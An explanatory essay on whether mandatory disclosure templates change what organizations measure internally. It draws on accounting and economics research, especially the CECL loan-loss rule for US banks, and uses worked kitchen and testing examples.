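# Do Standardized Disclosure Templates Change What Organizations Measure Internally?

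## What is a disclosure template, and what would count as changing internal measurement?

A disclosure template is a fixed set of items, with definitions, that many organizations must report in the same form. Examples include company accounts, nutrition labels, trial registrations and emissions reports, and lawmakers have begun to write similar requirements for companies that train the most capable AI models. These templates exist mostly to inform outsiders such as investors, shoppers, doctors and regulators. Whether filling one in also changes what an organization knows about itself is a separate, harder question.

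A recent change in US bank accounting shows the difficulty. Under the old rule, a bank recorded a loss on its loans only once the loss had become probable. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, told banks to report the losses they expect over the remaining life of every loan, starting on the day they make it. Banks cannot estimate these losses from past defaults alone, so they need forecasts. *Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL) Standard and Banks’ Information Production* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible responses. A bank might start collecting information about borrowers and the local economy that it never had, or it might only change how it reports information it already had. The published figure could look the same in both cases.

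### Templates, free-form duties and standards

A field is one item in a template, such as grams of sugar per serving or a trial's primary outcome. A regulator can change a template by adding a field or, as with the loan losses, by redefining an existing one.

Bank supervisors define disclosure templates more precisely than most. The Basel Committee's *Disclosure requirements* (2026), the international rulebook for what banks must publish, sorts its forms by how much freedom the bank has. In a fixed template, the bank must complete the fields as instructed. It may delete a row that does not apply, but it may not renumber the others, so row 12 means the same thing at every bank. In a flexible template, the bank may choose its own layout as long as the content stays comparable and equally detailed. The Committee reserves the word "table" for requirements that mostly call for prose, such as a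 description of how the board manages risk, and the bank usually chooses the format. The Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* extends the standardization to individual fields by giving each one its own ID.

The freedom matters because an organization that must "describe its main risks" can describe whatever it already has data on and never has to produce a number it lacks. A defined field removes most of that choice. Even in a fixed template, though, a bank may leave out information it considers meaningless to readers if it explains why and describes the portfolios it left out. A defined field also depends on agreement about how to measure the thing being reported. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, advise governments to look for other tools where no such agreement exists.

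A duty to report is also different from a duty to meet a standard. Banks must hold a minimum amount of capital, and separately they must publish how much they hold. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), in *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, suspect that reporting rules are popular partly because they look less intrusive than traditional regulation, which compels particular actions rather than disclosure. A bank subject to a capital minimum has to calculate its capital anyway, so the matching field in the template may only copy a number the bank already had to produce. Loan-loss figures affect reported profit and regulatory capital, so a bank has reasons to care about them well beyond disclosure. Anyone who credits a template with new measurement has to rule out these other causes first.

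### Four levels of change

Suppose a city requires every large school kitchen to report how many grams of food it throws away per meal served. Four things might change.

1. What the kitchen reports. It starts sending in a number. The cook may have guessed it, or copied a typical value from a catering handbook.
2. What the kitchen measures. It buys a scale, and someone weighs the bins after lunch.
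3. What managers use. The head of the kitchen looks at the weights when she plans next week's menu. She may still decide to change nothing, because the children who do like the rice would go short.
4. What the kitchen does. It cooks less rice on Tuesdays, and less food ends up in the bins.

Evidence of one of these levels is not evidence of the others, so a kitchen that reaches the fourth has not necessarily reached the first three. A kitchen that fears a bad headline might cut its portions before anyone has weighed anything. Another might have weighed its bins for years and only now be publishing the result. A third might weigh them every day, type the total into the form and never look at it again.

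Accounting researchers use the term "real effect" for a change that a reporting rule causes in an organization's decisions or conduct, rather than in its reports. The term covers the third and fourth levels. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015) describes reporting as feeding back into corporate decisions. In the European Accounting Association post *Real effects of disclosure regulation* (2017), Thorsten Sellhorn observes that effects outside the report are the main purpose of some newer rules, such as those on social responsibility reporting or executive pay.

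Disclosure can have a real effect without any new measurement. Chandra Kanodia and Haresh Sapra, whose work appears in Chicago Booth's *The Observer Effect in Accounting*, reject the common assumption that accounts don't affect the reality they record. Managers care how the market reads their accounts, so changing what the accounts show can change what managers do. A manager might drop a project because investors can now see its costs, even though she already knew them to the dollar.

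### Seeing the second level from outside

Outsiders can read an organization's report and often observe its conduct, but its internal measurements are private. Leuz and Wysocki note that most studies go from the rule to its economic consequences without examining the steps in between. Kim and colleagues write that information production in banks is "not directly observable", so they look for indirect evidence of it.

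Hiring is one sign that internal measurement has changed. If a rule forces banks to gather and analyze new information, somebody has to do the work, so Kim and colleagues count job advertisements connected to the new loan-loss rule. They also use the advertisements as a proxy for software spending, because earlier research links demand for skilled staff to investment in computer systems. The count can miss changes, since a bank can hire consultants or buy a finished credit model without advertising a job. It can also overstate them, because a new employee may work only on the filing itself.

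Software purchases would be the most direct sign that a company has acquired new measuring tools, but a purchase does not prove use. Forecast accuracy is closer to a measure of what managers know. If a rule has taught them something, their predictions about their own company should improve. But forecasts at all companies improve in a calm year, so better accuracy alone does not show that the rule had an effect.

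Other traces are further removed from measurement itself. Product composition is hard to fake because a chemist can test a packaged food, but it belongs to the fourth level, so the researcher has to infer whether the company measured anything. Kim and colleagues make the same kind of inference from loan defaults. Relabelling old information does not make a borrower repay, so a change in defaults would at least suggest that more than the reporting had changed. The last trace is the pattern of the reported values, which requires a separate method.

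### Difference-in-differences

Most of the better studies of disclosure rules use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in a group subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. For example, if the city's rule covers large kitchens and exempts small ones, a researcher could ask both groups whether they own a scale.

| Kitchens that own a scale | Year before | Year after | Change |
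|---|---|---|---|
| Large (must report) | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| Small (exempt) | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

The estimated effect is (70 − 30) − (35 − 20) = 25 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate of 40 points, including 15 that probably had a cause other than the rule, such as cheaper scales.

The answer is right only if the large kitchens would also have moved by 15 points without the rule. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) explain this condition, called parallel trends, in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*. Researchers can't check it directly, because they can't observe what the large kitchens would have done without the rule. It helps to check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but a shock in the year of the rule can still distort the result. For example, the loan-loss rule reached large public banks in January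 2020, just before the pandemic.

A second condition is that kitchens don't react before the rule takes effect. If many large kitchens bought scales when the city announced the rule, the "before" figure might be 45% instead of 30%, and the estimate would drop to 10 points even though the rule had the same effect. The exempt group must also stay unaffected, because if small kitchens copy their larger neighbours, the rule will look weaker than it is.

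Even if the 25-point estimate is sound, it describes large kitchens and might be quite wrong for small ones. That is a problem when a regulator starts with the organizations that can best afford to comply. Even a perfect comparison of published waste figures is also evidence only about those figures, not about what kitchens measure internally.

Studies of disclosure rules often lack a good comparison group. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 covered all exchange-traded companies at once, and Leuz and Wysocki point out that early studies typically had to compare companies before and after the laws. They consider causal evidence on disclosure rules "still relatively rare".

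Rules that take effect in stages cause a subtler problem. For years, researchers analyzed them with a standard regression that sometimes uses early adopters as the comparison group for late adopters. If the early adopters are still improving because of the rule, the regression subtracts that improvement from the late adopters' result, which can make a helpful rule appear harmful. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 such estimates from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign flipped in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method, but only 2.8% to 3.9% of comparisons had both a sign flip and a statistically significant gap between the two estimates. He concludes that the problem may be less serious in practice than in theory. It looks worse in business research, where Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences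 Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, followed the same protocol for papers in *Management Science* and *Marketing Science* and found flips in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. Those comparisons come from fewer than 30 papers, however, so a single paper can move the figures. Neither sample includes the specialist accounting journals, which publish much of the work on disclosure. When reading an older study of a staged rule, it seems reasonable to trust the direction of the effect in most cases but to be less confident in its exact size.

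### Bunching

Bunching is an unusual cluster of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose the city publishes the names of all kitchens that waste more than 50 grams per meal. Away from the threshold, each one-gram range contains about 100 kitchens, but there are 160 between 49 and 50 grams and only 40 between 50 and 51. A researcher fits a smooth curve to the ranges further away, estimates that the two ranges next to the threshold should also contain about 100 kitchens each, and concludes that roughly 60 kitchens moved their number from above the threshold to below it.

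The method needs no exempt group, so it is useful where a rule covers everyone. But it cannot be used to determine which of the 160 kitchens moved, or how. Some may have cooked less, while others may have stopped counting wet napkins. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, make both points about company profits, where researchers have long noticed too few small losses and too many small gains. The pattern could come from accounting choices or from real business decisions. LSE Business Review's *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses* (2016) includes a milder reading, that companies may just dislike slight losses.

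This ambiguity limits what the data can show about internal measurement. The data can't distinguish a kitchen that keeps its actual waste to 49.5 grams, and so almost certainly weighs it, from one that just writes down 49.5 and may not own a scale.

The size of the steps matters too. In ten-gram steps, the same kitchens give 1,060 below the line and 940 above, and a fourfold gap shrinks to about 13%. Researchers studying company profits have long argued over choices like this. Critics argued that the gap at zero came from how researchers scaled earnings by company size and selected their samples. Burgstahler and Chuk reply that the critics' own choices hid a real gap, partly because they used the same step width for companies of very different sizes. Their reply is persuasive on that point, and it also shows how much a bunching result can depend on how someone draws the chart.

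### Three expectations

People who write or study templates tend to expect one of three things from them.

The optimistic view is that an organization has to find something out to fill in a template honestly, and that its managers will then use what it learns. If that is right, researchers should see new staff and systems, better forecasts, and eventually different decisions, including some on matters the template does not ask about.

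Sceptics expect disclosure templates to make reports longer and change little else. Weil and colleagues describe a demanding cycle in which outsiders must notice the information, understand it and choose differently, and the organization must then notice their choices and respond. If any of these steps fails, the organization has little outside reason to do more than satisfy the template's wording, and it can keep the form separate from its everyday work, which sociologists call decoupling. Weil and colleagues warn that some policies decline into "costly and irrelevant disclosure exercises".

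The third expectation is that templates distort effort toward the listed items. Weil and colleagues give the example of hospitals that must disclose some aspects of patient safety but not others. These hospitals may let unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients. Distortion is easy to mistake for success because the organization measures the listed item and responds to it. A kitchen, for example, could report less waste because it stopped serving vegetables. People who expect templates to help and people who expect distortion both predict that the listed number will improve. They disagree about what happens to unlisted outcomes, so researchers cannot tell which view is right by studying the listed number alone.

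## How could a form written for outsiders change what insiders measure?

If a number helped managers run an organization, they would presumably collect it without a regulator telling them to. Anyone who expects a template to improve internal measurement has to explain why managers weren't already collecting what it asks for. Roychowdhury, Shroff and Verdi (2019), in *The Effects of Financial Reporting and Disclosure on Corporate Investment*, a review of research on company accounts, offer two explanations. Gathering information takes money and attention, so managers may have sensibly decided that a figure wasn't worth collecting. Or they may have underrated it, because it is hard to know what information is worth before having it. In the first case, a new field on the template mostly adds expense and work, and managers will probably ignore the result. In the second, they may learn something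 useful.

### Routes to more measurement

Most directly, a form can require a figure that the organization doesn't have and must now produce. Whether it measures or guesses depends partly on whether anyone could detect a guess.

Once an organization has bought a scale or a database, using it for a second purpose costs little. Many companies use the same rules for their internal and published figures, partly because somebody would have to explain any differences between two sets of numbers. When a reporting rule changes, the internal accounts therefore tend to change too, and managers use those accounts to decide what to build or buy. According to Roychowdhury and colleagues, researchers usually give this link as the reason managers would learn from reporting rules, but have not tested it explicitly, probably because internal accounts are private.

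Shared figures can also mislead managers. The review describes a 2017 survey in which Graham and colleagues asked companies which tax rate they use to assess an investment. The relevant rate is the tax on the next dollar of profit, but managers often used the average rate, which the reporting rule had made readily available in their published accounts. Suppose a company pays 20% on average and 30% on any additional profit. A manager who uses the average rate expects to keep $80 of each extra $100 but will keep only $70, so she may approve projects that lose money. Graham and colleagues found evidence that using the average rate did lead to worse investments.

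Common definitions also make comparison possible. A cook whose kitchen wastes 80 grams per meal can't tell from that figure alone whether it is a lot. If all kitchens count the same things, the cook can see that a similar kitchen wastes 45 grams and look for the reason, much as a factory manager might with emissions data. Companies also learn about demand from their rivals' accounts, so errors can spread. Roychowdhury and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Beatty and colleagues, who found that companies invested more while a leading company in their industry was fraudulently overstating its profits. The larger the overstatement, the more the others invested. This fits the idea that managers use their rivals' figures, but that is hard to prove because companies in one industry share customers and costs, so a boom could cause both the fraud and the investment.

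Managers may also watch a figure because outsiders react to it. Kanodia and Sapra (2016) build their argument on such reactions in *A Real Effects Perspective to Accounting Measurement and Disclosure*. Investors can see how much cash leaves a company, but they rely on its accounts to learn how much went into new machines and how much into running costs. Accountants find this split hard to measure. If investors don't trust it, they may look mainly at cash, and an extra $10 million spent on machines will look to them much like a rise in running costs. A manager who cares about this year's share price then has a reason to buy fewer machines, even if she is sure they would pay for themselves. With a more reliable split, she can invest without investors mistaking the spending for running costs. According to the Chicago Booth summary of Kanodia and Sapra's work, investment tends to improve when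 investors judge a company by its earnings report and to get worse when they judge it by net cash flow.

Kanodia and Sapra set aside cases in which new information helps the person who receives it, such as a farmer who learns how much rain to expect. They assume that a manager who must disclose something already knows it, so their argument is about decisions and conduct, not internal measurement. Disclosure may still affect measurement indirectly, since a manager who expects investors to judge her on a number in March will probably want to see it in January, though she has no such reason to track a field that nobody reads.

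Finally, disclosure rules can lead to more measurement by making executives personally responsible for the numbers. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a public company must certify its accounts. An executive who could be prosecuted over a number has a good reason to ask where it came from, and the person she asks may have to go and find out. The same law makes managers assess their internal controls, the checks that keep a company's records accurate. Roychowdhury and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Feng and colleagues, which found that companies with serious weaknesses in their inventory controls sold their inventory more slowly and wrote off more of it, and that they improved after fixing the weaknesses. Better records are a plausible explanation, because a company that doesn't know what is in its warehouse will order badly. But a better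 manager could also have arrived and fixed the records and the ordering together. Even if accurate records did help, the study doesn't show whether requiring executives to sign the accounts makes anyone check the records.

The evidence for all these routes is hard to interpret because a rule that informs managers usually informs investors too. Better decisions may therefore come from closer supervision rather than from what managers learned. Roychowdhury and colleagues describe the idea that managers learn from the reporting process as "still in its infancy".

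### Routes to no change, or to harm

A template adds nothing to internal measurement if managers already have the figure, though outsiders' reactions to it may still change what they do.

Organizations can also fill in a template without letting it affect their work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of this decoupling. Schools and hospitals depend on the confidence of governments, professions and the public, and they earn it partly by having the departments, policies and procedures that people expect. But these expectations are too general to fit every case. For example, an official curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular class. A school would teach badly if it followed every rule to the letter but lose support if it openly ignored the rules, so it keeps the official structure and lets teachers work around it.

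Close measurement threatens this arrangement because it creates a record of the gap, so Meyer and Rowan expect such organizations to avoid data on their own results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", they write, and hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud, since staff may be working hard and in good faith to make things work behind the official structure.

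Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that organizations will prefer fields about procedures to fields about results. A kitchen, for example, would rather report that it has a waste-reduction plan than how much food it throws away. The theory also suggests that decoupling will be harder where outsiders can judge the output for themselves, as they can with packaged food. Meyer and Rowan use their claims about hospitals and schools as illustrations and don't test them, so the theory is more useful for making predictions than as evidence that decoupling is common.

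A template can also change behaviour for the worse by drawing effort toward the listed items. Under economist Charles Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Under psychologist Donald Campbell's law, heavy use of an indicator in decisions corrupts both the indicator and the activity it measures. In a familiar example from Soviet planning, factories made the largest nails they could when targets were set by weight and the smallest when targets were set by number.

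Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this happens even when everyone is honest. In a simple version of their model, a worker has two tasks and her employer can measure only one. She puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the other. Her wage is a fixed sum β plus a bonus at rate α for measured output. Her payoff is then

β + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

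where C is the personal cost of her total effort. The last term is the cost to her of an uncertain income, which grows with her dislike of risk (r) and with the amount of luck in the measurement (σ²). The way she divides her effort affects only αt₁. If α is zero, she has no reason to neglect either task. If α is even slightly above zero, she can raise her pay at no cost by moving effort from the second task to the first, so the second gets none. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage. That conclusion assumes that people do some work without a bonus, which seems realistic for most jobs.

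Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the argument to paying teachers by test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who cheated outright in 1989 by giving her geography classes answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating.

The model applies to a disclosure template only if outsiders reward good figures, because the template itself offers no reward. If outsiders ignore the figures, the template neither distorts effort nor puts pressure on anyone. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for distorted effort is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. An organization could likewise create a separate unit for the items in a template. That might protect the unlisted work, but it comes close to decoupling, because the people who fill in the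 form would no longer do most of the organization's work.

Gaming can leave managers knowing less than before. If kitchen staff start tipping leftovers somewhere else, a manager who used the bin weights to plan menus can no longer rely on them. Something similar may happen in companies. Roychowdhury and colleagues describe a 2008 study by McNichols and Stubben, who found that companies invested too much in the years when they overstated their earnings. Those deciding on investments may have believed figures that their colleagues had inflated. But a company might also invest to make inflated figures look credible, and bad accounts make it easier for managers to waste money.

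### The incentive not to find out

An organization that must disclose only what it knows is free to remain ignorant, and the duty to disclose can make ignorance more attractive.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. When disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. Consumers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a company that is hiding something from one that never tested, so a company benefits from withholding a bad result. When disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests has to publish the result, good or bad.

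Testing is therefore worth more to a company under the voluntary rule, because the company can withhold a bad result. Consumers also treat an untested company worse under that rule, since it might be hiding something. Under a mandatory rule that everyone obeys, a company that discloses nothing hasn't tested, so consumers assume that its product carries the average risk. With both incentives gone, fewer companies test, though some still do because testing is cheap for them. Consumers see every result, but from fewer tests, and Polinsky and Shavell show that society may be better or worse off overall.

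Liability law can remove the problem. If a company must compensate customers for all harm, however careful it was, customers no longer need to worry about the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The company still wants to know the risk, because it will pay for any harm and must set its price accordingly. A negligence rule doesn't remove the problem, because a company that took proper care owes customers nothing.

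Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of something from mere foreknowledge, which only lets one party learn a fact earlier. He concludes that sellers investigate too much when they may keep bad news to themselves, and that requiring disclosure is desirable. That result depends on the seller and the buyer starting with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who already suspects water under her foundations. If she hires a surveyor, she will have to show buyers the report. If she doesn't, buyers will group her with other owners who never had a survey, many of whom have no reason to worry. She may therefore avoid the survey, even though it could lead to repairs. This is a serious problem for templates,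 because the organizations that most need to investigate also have the strongest incentive to avoid it.

Companies may also gather less information if disclosing it would help their rivals. *Welfare Effects of Endogenous Information Acquisition and Disclosure in Duopoly Markets* (Miwa, 2016) models two companies that are unsure how strong demand will be and can pay for better forecasts. A company that learns demand is high will produce more. If it has to publish the forecast, its rival will produce more too, which lowers the price and makes the forecast less valuable to the company that paid for it.

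Miwa measures a forecast's precision on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). Without disclosure, each company chooses a precision of 1 − 2√k/s, where k reflects the cost of information and s the uncertainty about demand. With disclosure, it chooses 1 − (2 + γ)√k/s, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the similarity of the two products. If k is 4, s is 10 and γ is 0.5, disclosure lowers precision from 0.6 to 0.5. The result depends on the kind of information. Miwa notes that Ganuza and Jansen (2013) found that disclosure increases the incentive to learn when companies are uncertain about their own costs. So the competition argument does not imply that every template field will reduce measurement.

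### A worked illustration

In an invented example, a company is considering a test that costs 2 and gives it information worth 3 for its own purposes. The test has a 0.2 probability of finding a problem, and disclosing that problem would cost the company 10.

| Rule | If it tests | If it doesn't test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 | Test |
| Must disclose what it knows | 3 − 2 − (0.2 × 10) = −1 | 0 | Don't test |
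| Must disclose, and a blank field costs 2 | −1 | −2 | Test |

Because it would have to disclose the result, the company skips a test that it would otherwise have run for its own benefit. It would run the test if leaving the field blank carried a large enough penalty, which in this case means any penalty above 1. The penalty could be a fine, or it could come from readers who assume the worst about a blank field, as they might with an AI developer's safety report.

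A blank-field cost of 2 would not be enough to make a company with stronger suspicions test. If the chance of finding a problem is 0.5, testing yields 3 − 2 − 5 = −4, so the company will leave the field blank and accept the cost of 2. With these numbers, that cost leads only companies that put the chance of a problem below 0.3 to test. The most worried companies still avoid testing, like Bar-Gill and Porat's homeowner.

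The illustration leaves out what happens to problems that nobody finds. If every such problem eventually came to light and caused the same loss of 10, a company with a 0.2 chance of a problem would expect to lose 2 by not testing and only 1 by testing. It would then test even if it lost nothing by leaving the field blank. The illustration also treats the loss from a blank field as fixed. If that loss comes from readers' suspicions, it will probably shrink when most companies leave the field blank, because readers can then infer little about any one company from a blank.

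It also assumes that companies obey. A company could test, find a problem and claim it never tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can at least sometimes discover what a company knows, for instance by making employees testify under oath. But stricter enforcement doesn't necessarily produce more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies sellers who owe damages if they withhold an estimate of an asset's value. In his model, sellers disclose less often when the damages rise or when buyers are more likely to catch them. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who discloses nothing.

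Finally, the illustration has only one test, but real companies can choose an easier one. Suppose a superficial test costs 0.5, tells the company nothing useful and has only a 0.02 chance of finding the problem. Its payoff is −0.5 − (0.02 × 10) = −0.7, which is better than −1 for the proper test and −2 for leaving the field blank, so the company runs the superficial test and fills in the field.

A regulator can respond by specifying the test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose would not harm testing if the government could perfectly control what companies test, but that regulators don't know enough to do so. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider. Manufacturers don't have to test for a heavier rider or find out how long the brake cables last.

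## Did new accounting rules make companies collect information they lacked?

In the 1980s, many US employers promised to pay for their workers' healthcare after retirement but recorded the cost only as they paid the bills. When the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the US accounting rules known as GAAP, planned to make them report the full future cost, one of its project managers told *Business Week* that employers "honestly weren't measuring this". Some didn't know which family members they were covering. Shroff (2017), in *Corporate investment and changes in GAAP*, cites her remark as an example of how managers might learn something new about their own company from a reporting rule.

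### Learning or loan contracts?

Shroff looked for the same effect across 49 rule changes. A company that adopts a new rule often has to book a one-off adjustment to bring its old figures into line, and the size of the adjustment shows how much the rule changed its accounts. *Managerial Investment and Changes in GAAP*, Shroff's summary of an earlier version of the study, covers changes between 1991 and 2007. Companies later spent less on equipment and research if their adjustments were unfavourable, and more if they were favourable.

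That effect is real, but learning is only one possible cause. The terms of bank loans are another. Suppose a loan requires a company to keep its reported net worth above $100 million, and the company reports $125 million. A new rule that lowers the reported figure by $20 million leaves $5 million of room instead of $25 million, even though the business hasn't changed. Managers may then avoid risky projects, because one bad result would put the company in breach. Some loan contracts apply whatever accounting rules are in force, while others exclude rule changes from the calculation. In the earlier version, Shroff found that rule changes affected investment through loan terms only where the contract applied the new rules, so loan terms explain part of the effect.

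To test for learning, he sorted the rules by hand according to whether complying would probably give managers new information. The informative group included rules on retirees' healthcare and on the future cost of dismantling plants and cleaning up sites. It excluded a rule on employee stock options, because companies already published the cost in the notes to their accounts and only had to move it into the profit calculation. Rules on business segments may not inform managers either, because they require figures that managers already see. The adjustment predicted investment only for the informative rules.

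The result depends on how Shroff sorted the rules, though he ran a check on the sorting. Investors also learned from the new figures and might have pressed managers to change course. Shroff thinks this is less likely because the informative rules left managers a lot of discretion over what to report, which they could have used to hide bad decisions from shareholders. He concedes he can't rule out reactions from customers and suppliers. He also inferred from companies' spending that managers had learned something, and didn't observe what the companies measured.

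Cheng, Cho and Yang (2018) looked instead at how well managers predict their own company's results after a change in accounting for goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. Companies used to write goodwill off in fixed instalments, which takes only arithmetic. SFAS 142, a rule from 2001, made them test regularly whether the acquired business was still worth the recorded amount, which usually requires forecasting its cash flows. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2018 study found that managers at affected companies then published more accurate forecasts of their results, which is consistent with managers having learned something from the tests. But managers also have some freedom over when to record a loss in goodwill's value, and they could use it to steer reported profits toward a forecast, making the forecast look more accurate.

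### Buying systems before the new accounts appeared

*Accounting Standards Updates, Investments in Accounting Information Systems*, a doctoral dissertation (Gelsomin, 2022), uses quarterly filings to track companies' purchases of accounting systems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to disclose any significant change to their internal controls each quarter, and a major new accounting system counts as one. Companies would otherwise keep these purchases private.

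He studied two rules. The revenue rule of 2014 made companies identify each promise in a customer contract, divide the price among the promises and record revenue as they fulfilled each one. Verizon spent three years and thousands of hours preparing for it. The lease rule of 2016 put ordinary rental agreements on the balance sheet for the first time.

Gelsomin compared companies that the rules affected heavily, such as those with large rent commitments or many customers who paid in advance, with companies they affected less. He followed both groups from three years before FASB announced each rule to three years after. The heavily affected companies became 12% more likely to disclose a material investment in information systems. Much of the spending went on broad systems that connect purchasing, sales and staffing, which do far more than either rule required.

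The timing makes this persuasive. The window closed before the rules took effect, so investors had not yet seen any of the new figures, and their reactions can't have prompted the purchases. Still, only about one company in six disclosed any such investment between 2011 and 2018. Many of the rest presumably managed with existing systems, spreadsheets or extra staff, and some may have bought systems without disclosing them.

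To see whether the systems helped, Gelsomin also compared affected companies that invested in them with affected companies that didn't. Among the companies that invested, material weaknesses in controls fell by 16% of their average level, including weaknesses unrelated to revenue or leases. The delay before announcing earnings also fell, by 6% of its mean absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a company's delay from the average. If that distance were ten days, the delay would have fallen by about 14 hours. These companies' spending on equipment also began to follow their own profitability more closely and their stock market valuation less, which is more relevant to the third level of change.

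Companies that buy a system may simply have better managers, so Gelsomin uses exposure to the rules to predict which companies would buy one. This method works only if the rules improved companies' information solely through new systems, which seems doubtful because employees also had to read the contracts. The estimated effect of the software might therefore include what employees learned by reading. This hardly matters for whether the rules led companies to find things out, since the reading was also a response to the rules.

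Accounting Today's *Companies struggling with lease accounting standard, coronavirus* describes a survey of 240 accountants in which 58% of the public companies discovered embedded leases while preparing for an audit under the new rule. These are leases inside larger contracts, such as a storage agreement that reserves a particular warehouse. Companies had already been reporting their future rent in the notes to their accounts, so the discoveries suggest that some of those notes were incomplete. Gelsomin points out that companies often take less care over a number in a note than over one in the main statements, so where a disclosure appears may affect how hard companies look for the information.

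Many organizations told FASB that their existing systems couldn't handle the lease rule and that they had to collect a lot of data, according to NYSSCPA's *FASB's Review of Leases Identifies High Costs and Varied Outcomes for Lessees*. WICPA's *FASB reviews decade of lease standards* (2025) puts the average cost of implementation at about $450,000 per company.

### The expected-loss rule for banks

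The most detailed evidence comes from CECL, the new loan-loss rule for US banks. Suppose a bank makes 100 five-year business loans of $100,000 each. It expects four borrowers to fail and expects to recover half of their debt, so it expects to lose 4 × $50,000 = $200,000.

| Event | Old rule (incurred loss) | CECL (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|
| The bank makes the loans | $0 | $200,000 |
| The economic outlook worsens, and the bank now expects six failures | $0 | $300,000 |
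| One borrower gets into serious trouble | $50,000 | $300,000 |

Each figure is the total the bank has set aside by that point, ignoring interest and repayments.

Kim and colleagues circulated their study of the rule in 2023. The Federal Reserve's profile of Anya V. Kleymenova, one of the four researchers, lists it as a 2026 publication in *The Accounting Review*. In the 2023 version, they use data from 2017 to 2021 to compare 150 large public banks that adopted CECL in January 2020 with 134 smaller or private banks that stayed on the old rule. They exclude banks that used a pandemic law to postpone adoption. This makes the comparison clearer, but small, unprepared banks were the most likely to postpone, so the adopters in the study were probably better prepared than average.

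The first result concerns provisions, the amounts banks set aside each quarter for bad loans. A provision is timely if the bank makes it before the loans go bad. Adopters set aside 32 cents more than before adoption for each dollar by which bad loans rose over the next two quarters, relative to the change at other banks. The increase is 51 cents if it includes the one-off adjustment on the day of adoption.

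The improvement came from business and commercial property loans, which banks assess one at a time. Kim and colleagues found no significant improvement for mortgages and consumer loans. Banks had typically set aside about a year's expected losses on these loans under the old rule, so CECL changed less.

They also report that provisions at the adopting banks better reflected the future of local economies, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the improvement came from reducing an error. After 2020, banks in general set aside more when their local economies were about to improve, when they should have set aside less. This error almost disappeared at the adopting banks. The error depends on how the researchers set up the regression, but the difference between the two groups is stable across setups.

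This evidence does not prove that banks gained new information. The new rules let them record losses that they already expected but had not been allowed to report, which alone would make provisions timelier.

### Did the banks already have the information?

Kim and colleagues raise this doubt, and one piece of evidence against it is their count of job advertisements that mention CECL. Banks began hiring a few years before 2020. Advertisements dipped when the pandemic began and surged in 2021, after the initial adoption work was done. Some of the jobs were for auditors, who might do little more than check the filing, but others involved analyzing data or dealing with borrowers. The researchers also counted advertisements for similar occupations at smaller banks, which had no reason to mention CECL yet, and found that the number stayed fairly stable.

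The main test uses loan defaults, which a change in reporting alone shouldn't affect. Banks that had learned more about their borrowers could reduce defaults by choosing borrowers better and stepping in sooner when a borrower got into difficulty.

Kim and colleagues used a different comparison group for this test because only the largest banks file the confidential loan-by-loan data with the Federal Reserve, and none of those banks still used the old rule. They compared 26 US banks with the US arms of eight foreign banks, which had switched to a similar international rule, IFRS 9, in 2018. They counted a business loan as defaulting if it fell 90 days behind within the next four quarters.

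After CECL took effect, defaults fell at the US banks relative to the foreign-owned ones. The drop appeared among both existing and new borrowers and was larger for riskier loans. It was significant for private companies but not for public ones, which makes sense if information was the cause, because banks can already find a lot of information about public companies. The drop was also larger at banks that had advertised more CECL jobs.

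Banks may also see fewer defaults because they lend less and turn away their weakest applicants, without knowing anything new. Yang (2025), in *How Does Loan Loss Accounting Influence Bank Lending?*, argues that recording losses earlier makes it more costly for banks to hold the capital regulators require against loans, which makes them less willing to lend. But Kim and colleagues get similar results when they look only at loans made before 2020. They also find that the new borrowers after adoption were, if anything, smaller and riskier on paper, and that lending did not differ significantly between the two groups of banks.

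These checks make the learning explanation more likely than the alternative, but they don't settle the question. The comparison group has only eight banks, and CECL took effect just before the pandemic. Kim and colleagues sorted banks in the same way for the 2008 financial crisis and found no comparable difference in provisions, but they accept that large banks might have handled the 2020 recession differently even without CECL. A bank can also keep a loan from falling 90 days behind by giving the borrower more time to pay, which would lower the count of defaults even if the bank had learned nothing.

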